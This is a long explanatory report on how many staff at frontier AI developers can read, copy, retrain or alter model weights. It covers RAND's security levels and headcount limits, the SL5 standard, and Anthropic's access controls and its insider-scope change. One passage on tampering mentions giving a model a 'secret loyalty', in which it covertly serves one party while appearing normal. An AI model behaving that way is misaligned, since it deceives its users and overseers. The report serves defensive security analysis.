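# How many employees can reach model weights and training systems at frontier AI developers

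## What counts as access to a model's weights, training or deployment?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees can copy those models, retrain them or change the version that the public uses. The number of employees who can do these things affects how easily someone could steal a model or secretly tamper with one, but the companies do not usually publish it. These employees are also hard to count from outside because "access" covers several different powers, and one employee may have some of them but not others.

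### Weights and their copies

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the model works well. The weights then contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

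The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. Anthropic points out in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the thief could also run it on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards.

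A company can't just lock its weights away, because a model is almost useless if nobody can run it. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, weights have to be online in two places: the servers that run its models for ChatGPT users and developers, and the research infrastructure that trains new models.

There are usually more copies than that. Developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, during training; Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe this as routine. RAND lists five environments that need protection: the training cluster, the research environment for experiments on trained models, internal deployment for the company's own staff, the public service, and the machines of any other organisation that runs its own copy. The same model may be in several of these at once. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that, after a security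 incident, it had paused running frontier models inside research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. So the models had been running there, as well as on the servers that answer customers. RAND also allowed for untracked copies, since a researcher may put the weights on a separate server to work with them.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that many people have access to a model's weights because collecting data, training the model and refining it afterwards take an immense effort from many teams. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, named some of the jobs that involve access in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*): developers who train models, engineers who build the underlying infrastructure,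 and interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally.

RAND judged that most uses of a model's weights do not require unrestricted read access to all of them. But it also noted that popular debugging and interpretability tools give users all the weights anyway, so some people probably have more access than their work requires.

### Five kinds of access

The most common kind of access is using a model through an interface. When a recruiter at the company asks the in-house assistant to shorten a job advertisement, her text goes to a server that uses the weights to compute a reply, and only text comes back. Nevo remarked that in this sense all of us have access to the big models' weights, through a very limited opening. The recruiter can get whatever the model will produce, and the model may be one the company has not yet released. She cannot copy the weights or change how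 the model answers anyone else. A user might train an imitation on many of the model's answers, but it would be a different model, and possibly a much weaker one.

By access, people usually mean being able to read or copy the weights. An interpretability researcher, for example, opens a checkpoint to find out which weights matter when the model translates French. If she can read the whole file, she can normally copy it. She could then run the model anywhere and, as Nevo noted, train away the restrictions the company built in. With read permission alone, she can alter her own copy but not the official one, which customers will keep using until someone replaces it.

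Running training jobs is a third kind of access. A training job is a program that runs on the company's computing cluster and creates or changes weights. For example, an engineer might start one in the evening to improve the model's handling of spreadsheets and find a new checkpoint in the morning. The engineer can give a model new skills or habits this way, although the result doesn't reach customers until someone deploys it. Whether the engineer can also read the weights depends on how the system is set up. A training job ordinarily has to load them, and RAND counts access to any code that can reach the weights as a "sensitive interaction", along with direct access to the weights.

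RAND also outlined a way for a researcher to train a model without reading its weights or holding a copy of them. The weights stay on a server with two limited interfaces. The researcher sends text in numerical form through the first and receives the output of the model's final layer. He sends back gradients through the second. These signals indicate how the output should have changed, and the server can use them to adjust the weights.

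A person can also shape a model without touching the weights or the cluster, by changing the code or data used in training. For example, someone on the data team might rewrite the rule that removes duplicate web pages, or correct a batch of example answers, and the next training job would pick up the change. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists machine-written training text, the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, evaluations, and training code among such material. A change to any of these can affect every later model that uses it. The person who makes the change gets no copy of the weights and may have little idea how much difference it will make. Companies can control the ability to change training inputs separately from access to weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one set of approvals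 for merging code into the live version of its research infrastructure and another for opening the storage accounts that contain weights.

Deployment changes are the fifth kind, and they cover anything that alters what users receive. This may be a new set of weights or just a few lines of text. For example, a product engineer can make the assistant give shorter answers by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, without changing any weights. Changing the filters can also alter what users receive while leaving the weights the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it ran separate models to screen inputs and outputs for help with biological weapons, and it could exempt vetted customers from some of that screening. An employee who administers these exemptions changes the product for those customers, but she doesn't need to be able to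 read the weights, and she can't give the model new skills through the settings.

An engineer who remembers every decision in a model's design knows something that a competitor would value, but does not have the model itself. A later RAND report points out that weights can sit on a few secured servers, whereas research insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Permission, reach and time

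Authorised access is what a company has deliberately granted a person, while effective access is what that person can actually reach, which can be much wider. For example, someone may change teams and keep an old permission, or a role meant for one task may also open unrelated storage. OpenAI mentioned dependence on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles" when it explained why it had built a tool to steer staff towards narrower ones. Anthropic's list of threats includes privilege escalation, in which someone with legitimate but limited access extends it to sensitive data such as weights. Physical access also counts, and Shah and colleagues ask who can get into which buildings and clusters as well as who can log in.

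A company can count authorised access from its own permission records. It can only estimate effective access, by searching for stray copies and hiring testers to try to break in, because its records don't include undiscovered security flaws. The records can also make access look wider than it is. Under two-party control, which requires a second person's approval, a hundred people may be eligible to open the weights while none of them can do so alone. Shah and colleagues reflect this distinction in their goal of limiting how many people can reach weights "unilaterally".

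The number of people with access depends on whether the count includes those who have it only temporarily. People with standing access hold it continuously, while people with time-limited access must request it for a set period. OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 both described automatically expiring permissions to access weights. Under such a system, an engineer who opened the weights for two hours in March has no access in April but can request it again. Anthropic's security standard groups people who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights with people who have persistent access, which is sensible if the concern is what an employee could do next month.

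Expiring permissions are one application of least privilege, which Shah and colleagues describe as giving access only to individuals who need it, and only for the time that they need it. These two limits can change independently. For example, a company that shortens its grants from a month to a day may drastically cut the number of people with live access at any moment without changing how many can request it.

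### An invented company

Suppose a company, Northmere, employs 1,000 people and has just finished a new model. Forty of them have standing permission to read its weights. Another 110 may request permission for a day at a time, and 15 of these have it on a typical afternoon. Northmere also has a copy of the finished weights in an old backup folder. Nobody has noticed that a forgotten setting leaves this folder open to all 350 engineers and researchers, including the 150 who have permission or may request it.

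| Question about the new model | People |
|---|---|
| Who can use it through the in-house assistant? | 1,000 |
| Who can read its weights at any time without asking? | 40 |
| Who has permission to read them this afternoon? | 55 |
| Who holds that permission or may request it? | 150 |
| Who could in fact read them? | 350 |
| Who can start a training job from it? | 220 |
| Who can change code or data that feed its training? | 400 |
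| Who can make a deployment change with a colleague's approval? | 60 |
| Who can make one alone, in an emergency? | 6 |

Every row is a correct answer to "how many people have access?" A spokesman for Northmere could truthfully tell a journalist that 4 per cent of the staff have standing access to the weights, and an auditor who found the backup folder could truthfully say 35 per cent. Neither figure shows that at least 70 people without permission to read the weights can start training jobs, or that six on-call engineers can change the live product by themselves. A published number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of access it counts, whether it includes people who may request access, and whether anyone has tested it. RAND likewise proposed separate limits for running one's own code on the weights with restricted output, for working on them directly in an isolated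 network, and for making copies.

### Why the number matters

The number of people with full read access to a model's weights matters because any one of them could steal the weights. If each of *n* people can be relied on with probability *p*, and their choices are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *p*ⁿ. Rodriguez and Harris recorded Nevo's example of 50 employees whom a chief executive trusts at 98 per cent each, which gives a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The 98 per cent is a supposition, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 per cent, the risk is about 5 per cent with 50 people and 39 per cent with 500. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a model's confidentiality, which theft breaches, from its integrity, which secret alteration breaches, and note that even junior staff who work on training have hands-on access to the training systems, the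 data and the weights. For tampering, the relevant number is the size of the smallest group that could alter a model's behaviour unnoticed, for instance by giving it a secret loyalty, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines as covertly advancing a particular party's interests while appearing to operate normally. A company might cut the number of people who can read its weights from 500 to 50 and still have one engineer who can change the model alone.

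## What do RAND's security levels say about how many people should have access?

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND proposed that no more than 100, 50 or 20 people should have access to a frontier model's weights, depending on the kind of access. These limits first apply at the third of its five security levels. The two higher levels keep the same limits and add isolated machines and closer supervision. AI companies have since mentioned RAND's security levels in their safety pledges.

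Sella Nevo wrote the study with four RAND colleagues (Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley) and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. They also read academic papers, government guidance and press reports. From these sources they listed 38 ways to steal weights, and they asked the experts how likely each was to work for different attackers. Then they assigned protective measures to security levels, looking for compromises where the experts disagreed. The published interview questions cover threats and protective measures, but not how many people could reach a company's weights. The study is therefore weak evidence of what companies were doing, as opposed to what experts thought they should do.

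### Five kinds of attacker, five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined one security level to counter each class (SL1 to SL5). The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 must also have taken every measure in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Limit on the number of people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None |
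| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | None |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 100, 50 or 20, by kind of access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | As at SL3 |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | As at SL3, and nobody works alone |

SL1 places few restrictions on staff. The company gives only relevant groups of employees access to the weights and logs which account used them. It can assign permissions by broad role, such as engineering or human resources. New employees get basic security training, and the company trusts them to keep sensitive files on its own machines.

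At SL2, a company stores the weights only on servers, not laptops, and anyone who works with them needs a physical security key. The security team tracks who has access to what and removes permissions that people no longer need. But "the full relevant development team" may have access, which could mean hundreds of people at a large company. RAND noted that SL2 does not address insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

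SL3 is the first level that should withstand a disgruntled employee. Nobody has standing access. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights. The company checks every employee's background and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems.

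An SL3 company also runs an insider-threat programme, which trains employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cited a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The company also hires outside testers and gives them an employee's credentials to find out how far an insider could get. This is one of the few measures at any level that directly tests effective access.

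At SL4, the weights are on physically separate machines, with hardware that limits how much data can leave. No one person or pair can get to these machines without further approval. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues have time to object. For vetting people with direct access, RAND pointed to the US military's reliability programme for personnel who work with nuclear weapons. It also suggested occasional integrity tests, but admitted that nobody knows how well they predict misconduct. Employees should know how to report illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, in case a senior manager is involved.

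At SL5, even authorised staff can't interact with the system unless another trusted person is present. Training, and any research that needs the weights, takes place on a network with no outside connection. The copies that serve users run inside tamper-proof devices that can answer queries but cannot output the weights, so no employee or group of employees could read them there. RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

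### The limits of 100, 50 and 20

RAND's largest limit is 100 people for "output-limited arbitrary access", which lets them run any code on the weights but returns only a small amount of data from the server. Up to 50 people may work on the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room where security staff prevent anyone from bringing storage devices in or out. Up to 20 may make copies of the weights.

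RAND did not explain why it chose these numbers, which do not vary with the size of the company. It also did not specify whether the same person can belong to more than one group. SL3 allows 100 people in total if the groups of 20 and 50 are both part of the group of 100, and 170 if the three groups are separate.

For the first group, RAND combines a limit on people with a limit on data. It suggested that each approved researcher might receive a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, and that the company should also cap the number of accounts with a quota, for example at 50. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a one-terabyte model, and fifty researchers working together would need 20 months. RAND recommended a wide safety margin because even part of a model might be useful to a thief.

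At SL3, RAND doesn't limit how many people can hold some of the powers described earlier. Any number of researchers can continue training a model through a restricted interface if the company trusts them and they have a concrete need. RAND also sets no limit on how many people can choose training data or write the system prompt. Administrators who maintain the permission system face the same reviews as other people who handle sensitive code, but RAND sets no maximum for them.

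Northmere, the invented company with 1,000 employees, would have to make large changes to reach SL3. The 40 people with standing access would lose that access. At most 50 of the 150 people who now hold or may request permission to read the weights could keep direct access, and they would have to work in the isolated room. Northmere would also have to delete the forgotten backup folder, since SL3 confines weights to a few centrally managed locations. But all 220 people who can start training jobs might keep that ability if the jobs ran through an interface the security team had approved.

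### Why RAND wanted fewer people

The study's main chapters and detailed benchmarks don't say how many people could read the weights at any company in 2024. The closest they come is reporting a disagreement among experts. Some insisted that weights would remain vulnerable unless companies drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to "the low tens". Others replied that such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The first group evidently believed that the usual number was well above the low tens, but either 60 or 600 people would fit that description.

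RAND nevertheless treated a reduction as pressing. In the study's summary, RAND called several recommendations "urgent priorities" for frontier developers.

In a newsletter about the study, RAND said companies could take several steps right away, including reducing the number of people authorised to access weights, running insider-threat programmes and hiring attackers to test their security. Cancelling permissions requires no new technology, unlike meeting SL5, which calls for devices that do not yet exist.

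Giving employees fewer permissions also protects against outsiders, because an attacker who takes over an engineer's account or laptop can reach whatever the engineer can. The engineer may only have made a mistake, and RAND attributed a large portion of insider risk to people with no malicious intent.

The experts also estimated a 60 to 80 per cent chance that a crime syndicate or a standard state operation could bribe or persuade an employee to help, and a chance of over 80 per cent for a top-priority state operation. These are rough averages of opinion about an average technology company with only SL1 protections, and an attempt counted as a success even if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. The scores are therefore not forecasts for any particular AI developer, but they help explain why RAND did not want to rely on employees' loyalty.

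Vetting can't remove the risk from insiders. RAND gave the example of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. If an intelligence service can miss a spy for that long, a company with fewer legal powers to investigate its staff probably can too.

The experts who opposed a drastic cut worried that it would hurt productivity, since researchers need to work with the models. RAND answered that companies could ease this trade-off by giving people more restricted ways to use the weights. Its limits of 50 and 100 people are higher than the "low tens" some experts wanted, and look like a compromise.

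Requiring a second person can reduce the risk even if the number of people stays the same. Suppose again that 50 employees have access and each is 98 per cent reliable, which gives a 64 per cent chance that at least one is unreliable. If a theft needs two unreliable people, the chance that the group contains them is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 0.26.

At 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance falls from about 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that each person's reliability is independent of everyone else's and that two unreliable colleagues would always find each other. It also assumes that an honest colleague would notice a bad request, which may be optimistic if she approves thirty requests a day.

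### Which level have companies reached?

In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some others were much lower. Thiergart was well placed to judge because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with AI companies on security, but she acknowledged that the companies' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere".

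The estimate may have been generous, because she also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 forbids this, so a company where it happened had not completed SL2. If most companies had yet to complete SL3, they had no particular reason to be within its limits of 100, 50 and 20.

A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also places most companies at SL2 or SL3. Newer estimates are hard to find. The closest is in RAND's July 2026 study of research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. This claim is tentative and the study uses a separate scale for knowledge, so it does not establish that companies have moved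 to higher security levels since Thiergart's talk.

Even an accurate level would leave out a lot about a company's security. RAND warned that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a list of measures can distract a company from its own weaknesses. An otherwise secure company may have a forgotten copy of the weights, and a thief needs only one. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security. So an outsider who learns that a company has taken most of the SL3 measures doesn't know whether the missing ones matter, or whether they include the limit on how many people have access.

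The levels also measure only protection against theft. RAND did not cover secret alteration of a model, although some of the same measures would help prevent it. Thiergart argued that sabotage would become more attractive as AI systems take over AI research, because a country might then lose its lead after even a short setback.

### Enclaves for the weights

The SL5 Task Force has since tried to turn RAND's highest level, SL5, into a standard that companies could meet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group includes decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and data centre operators. The first draft of the standard appeared in March 2026, and its acknowledgements name security chiefs or their deputies at Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates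 on measures that take years to prepare.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a network with no connection to the outside world, containing smaller zones called weight enclaves. All work that needs direct access to the weights would happen in an enclave, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively. They would have to submit it for testing, and only code with a valid cryptographic signature would run. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave the enclave, so that extracting the weights would take too long even if every other protection failed. Most researchers would work in the wider network and send requests to the model from there.

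Under this standard, a company sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. The lowest covers ordinary corporate access, and the highest covers the custodians of the weights. Staff at all levels fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The two highest levels also require interviews with the employee and referees. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. At least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

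The company rescreens custodians every 13 months, whereas RAND proposed every six months for SL3. But the standard adds continuous monitoring, which is most intensive for custodians. Its rules on access and personnel set no maximum number of custodians, so RAND's are the only published headcount limits in either framework.

The number of custodians could also be large. The March draft places every access point to the isolated network inside a secured area, which only people with custodian clearance may enter without an escort. Two of them must always be present. A researcher who never touches the weights would therefore need either the highest clearance or a custodian to accompany her all day. A company with several hundred researchers would have to clear many of them or employ many escorts. *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's later version of the vetting rule, refers more narrowly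 to people with unescorted access to the enclaves, which might allow a smaller group.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is adequate. A company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, while at SL5 its adversary is a state that could spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The later text therefore describes a second route, in which the government investigates employees under its existing powers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed help with personnel vetting as one form of support for willing AI companies. But Thiergart had said in her talk that government clearance was too slow for the industry, and that a very high proportion of its technical staff were not US citizens. If clearance excluded many of them, it could reduce the number of people with access far more than any limit in RAND's study,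 whether or not their jobs required access.

### Why knowledge is harder to confine

Enclaves that protect weights do not protect the techniques for making a good model. Brass-Gershovich, Nevo and colleagues call these techniques algorithmic insights, which they define as methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may take up only a few lines of code, and someone can explain it in a short conversation or read it on a colleague's screen. A hardware limit on outgoing data would make a terabyte of weights take years to copy out, but it would not stop an engineer from telling an outsider about an insight.

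Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned the latest methods could save years of work without seeing the weights.

In its 2024 study, RAND observed that many more employees need to know a model's design than need full access to its weights. Those who need to know the design include researchers who improve the model and engineers who make it run efficiently. This was one of RAND's reasons for concentrating on weights, which it considered easier to protect.

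Participants in the 2026 study rated human threats to insights as highly feasible for attackers of every class, whereas the experts had given amateurs and opportunistic hackers the lowest score for bribing or persuading an employee to steal weights. One likely reason is that an employee can reveal an insight just by talking, but has to get a huge file past the company's defences to steal weights.

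Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main protection. A company would divide its research so that each person learns only what their job requires and few people know a complete method. These divisions get stricter with each of their five insight levels. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme. The top two may require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

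These divisions would disrupt research more than limits on weights do, because researchers make progress partly by discussing one another's work. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose different levels, such as SL4 for weights but only SL2 for insights. Such a company could have 50 people who can access its weights and 500 who could explain how to build the model. It can revoke someone's access to the weights when they resign, but they will still know the method, so the 500 would also include former employees.

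## How does Anthropic control access to weights, and which employees fall outside its protections?

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it controls access to model weights, spread over several policies and reports since 2024. An engineer who wants to open a model's weights needs a colleague's approval, which expires automatically. The company has not published how many employees may request this access. Since May 2025, it has also excluded those employees from the attackers its main security standard is meant to stop.

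That standard comes from Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which ties a model's protections to how dangerous the model could be. A model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. RAND designed its similarly named SL3 to stop insiders in general, whereas the only insiders ASL-3 covers are those without access to the systems that process weights.

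### Asking to open the weights

Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an engineer who needs to open a checkpoint, for example to find out why a model has started giving garbled answers, must first prove her identity with a physical security key. She then gives a reason for needing the weights, and a second person must approve the request at that moment. Her access expires automatically after a limited period.

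Under this two-party control, one person or one account can no longer reach the weights alone. A thief who stole the engineer's password would still need her key, and even with both he would have to make a plausible request to one of her colleagues. The engineer would also have to make such a request if she wanted to sell the model to a competitor. Because permissions expire automatically, the security team has fewer active ones to watch at any time.

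But the rule does not limit how many employees may request the weights. Anthropic has not published that number or how often approvers refuse a request. A refusal rate of one in twenty would indicate that approvers read the requests, but a rate of zero could mean either that staff ask only when they have a good reason or that approvers agree to everything.

Anthropic also didn't say how long the permission lasts or who may act as the second person. An approver from another department is probably harder to draw into a theft than a friend at the next desk, but may be worse at judging whether the reason for the request makes sense. As Anthropic described it, the second person's role ends with the approval, whereas RAND's SL5 would require a colleague to be present throughout. Once the engineer has permission, Anthropic seems to rely on its logs, alarms and limits on outgoing data.

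Some employees may not have to go through the whole procedure. In the same report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. It had just introduced more than 100 controls, so the exceptions may not have let anyone skip the second approval. But an employee who could skip it would in effect have standing access.

An employee who could secretly rewrite the software that enforces this procedure would not need a colleague's consent, so Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code connected with weights and security systems. It required extra reviews for some changes and a cryptographic signature for every change, and it made a named team responsible for each of the most important parts of the code. The company used Claude to help review routine changes.

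Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025. It published the figure because its standard anticipated a share of 5 to 10 per cent. The standard also calls for minimising access to weights, but gives no number for this.

### Limits on outgoing data

An employee who has opened the weights inside Anthropic's systems still has to move them out before anyone else can use them. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where weights are stored, a measure it calls egress bandwidth control. Like RAND's quotas, this limit protects the weights because they are so large, and they would take a long time to transfer.

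Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives the size of the weights only as "multi-terabyte", and the company has not published its speed limit. But suppose that a model takes up 2 terabytes and that data can leave at 10 megabits a second, about the speed of a slow home connection. A byte is eight bits, so the model contains

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits,

and copying it out takes

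1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18.5 days.

The time changes in proportion to the limit:

| Speed limit on outgoing data | Time to copy out 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

The delay gives the company time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits a second, about 108 gigabytes can leave each day. If the security team spotted the unusual traffic after three days and cut the connection, the thief would have about 16 per cent of the model. At a gigabit a second, the whole model could be gone within hours. These figures assume that the limit covers everything that leaves the environment. Even 10 megabits a second is fairly loose by RAND's standards, since it would allow more than 3,000 times RAND's monthly quota for each researcher.

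A limit on how fast data can leave a company's systems hinders authorized employees as well as hackers. If the limit were tight enough, a company could let hundreds of researchers read the weights while only a handful of people could remove a copy, such as those who can raise the limit or who move models between data centres for their work. It would then be more important for outsiders to know how many people can remove a copy than how many can read the weights.

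Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were not very tight in 2025. The company called them preliminary and expected that over time they would become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Part of the immediate benefit was that staff had to work out where data was going before they could restrict it.

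Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says its computing clusters now also block all outgoing traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, in addition to the earlier limits on how fast it can leave. Anthropic has still not published those speed limits or the number of employees who can approve an exception.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

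Anthropic classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. Basic insiders have no persistent or time-limited access, while sophisticated insiders have persistent access or can request time-limited access. ASL-3 includes controls against basic insiders, but Anthropic put sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders out of scope.

The word "sophisticated" is a little misleading because it refers to an insider's access to these systems, not their hacking skill. A new graduate on the training team counts as a sophisticated insider even if they have never broken into anything, while a skilled hacker in the marketing department counts as a basic insider if they have no access.

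Anthropic does not claim that it can stop employees from stealing the weights if they have access or can request it, and nobody outside the company knows how many such employees there are. If there are 40, the exception is a small gap, but if there are 1,000, ASL-3's protection against insiders applies mainly to people who would have had trouble getting the weights anyway.

The category of sophisticated insiders is probably wider than the group permitted to read the weights. Systems that process weights include training clusters and the servers that handle customers' requests, and some staff may work on those machines without permission to open the weight files. At Northmere, the invented company, 150 people have permission to read the weights or may request it, while 220 can start a training job from them. If starting a training job counts as access to a system that processes weights, Northmere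 has at least 220 sophisticated insiders. A count of sophisticated insiders at Anthropic would therefore give an upper estimate of its authorised readers. Critics also dispute whether that count should include staff at the cloud companies whose machines run Claude.

Anthropic does not claim that its controls would be enough to stop out-of-scope employees, but the controls still apply to them. The engineer who wants to sell a model still needs her colleague's approval and faces the speed limit.

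Anthropic's definitions don't make clear whether ASL-3 should withstand an attack in which an outsider uses an insider. Anthropic includes criminal groups and corporate spies among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, and it lists coercion of employees among their possible methods. But if a criminal gang threatened an engineer who can request the weights, the gang would be in scope and the engineer would not.

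### A footnote changed before Claude Opus 4

The exception used to be much narrower. In the change log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) dates the current wording to 14 May 2025 and calls it a "minor revision" to a footnote. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 later in May 2025.

| Employee | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
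|---|---|---|
| Recruiter without access, acting alone | Not excluded | In scope |
| Researcher who can request access, acting alone | Not excluded | Out of scope |
| Recruiter without access, working for a foreign state | Excluded if "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |
| Researcher who can request access, working for a foreign state | Excluded if "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |

The most important change concerns researchers who act alone, because they need no government backing and may be the most ordinary kind of insider threat at an AI company. In the policy's summary, Anthropic describes ASL-3 as strong protection against "non-state attackers", a group that includes employees who steal weights for money. Someone who read only the summary would probably have assumed that the standard covered researchers acting alone.

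AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, called the exception dubious and said it probably covers many people. It also accused Anthropic of adding the exception at the last minute, presumably because the company had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version.

The timing fits this explanation. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so its policy required them, and a narrower standard was easier to meet. Anthropic may instead have seen the revision as clarifying a footnote that had never addressed ordinary employees with access. Anthropic gave no reason in the change log, and AI Lab Watch was inferring one.

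Anthropic did explain why ASL-3 leaves out states that target the company specifically. It expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning is plausible for a government with its own weapons scientists, but much less persuasive for an engineer acting alone, who could pass the weights to a group that has none. For sophisticated insiders, Anthropic commits in the 2025 footnote only to strengthening protections in preparation for higher security levels. When it announced the new protections, it similarly promised to keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

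Anthropic came closest to answering the critics in February 2026, when it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If the company could not defend against them then, it almost certainly could not nine months earlier. This makes AI Lab Watch's guess about the motive more likely but doesn't prove it.

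Like RAND, AI Lab Watch pointed out that outsiders can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders. Two-party control weakens this argument, since an outsider who takes over one engineer's account would still need a colleague's approval. The argument is stronger if the outsider bribes or threatens the engineer, because she knows which requests look normal and her colleague has little reason to doubt her. It is strongest for insiders with persistent access, who don't need a colleague's approval.

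### Ten controls and the missing caveats

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid", and began to publish risk reports every three to six months. It kept ASL-3 as a name for its stronger protections. The February report lists ten notable controls on weights. Anthropic doesn't divide them by the kind of attacker they hinder, but its descriptions suggest a rough division:

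| Control | What it does | Would it hinder an employee who has access? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down large transfers | Yes |
| Two-party control | Requires a second employee to approve access | Yes |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent staff from saving weights outside the company's perimeter | Yes |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Yes |
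| Device authorisation | Admits only approved, company-managed machines | Partly |
| Software allowlist | Lets only approved programs run on staff devices | Partly |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Partly |
| Hardware security keys | Protect against fake login pages | Little |
| Hourly re-authentication | Shortens the useful life of stolen credentials | Little |
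| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in one system from reaching others | Little |

At least three of the ten controls mainly protect against someone who has stolen an employee's credentials or broken into a less sensitive system. An employee who already has access uses her own key on her own company laptop, so these measures hardly affect her. The other controls could slow her down or expose her, but their value depends on details that Anthropic has mostly kept private.

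Two-party control is perhaps the most relevant of the ten to an insider. Its footnote in the February report says only that Anthropic removed some content for public safety. The missing text might describe an exception to the rule or how the system works.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, with information up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The most detailed public summary of the report's appendix on weights is *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. The summary lists ten controls and notes that Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them without saying which six.

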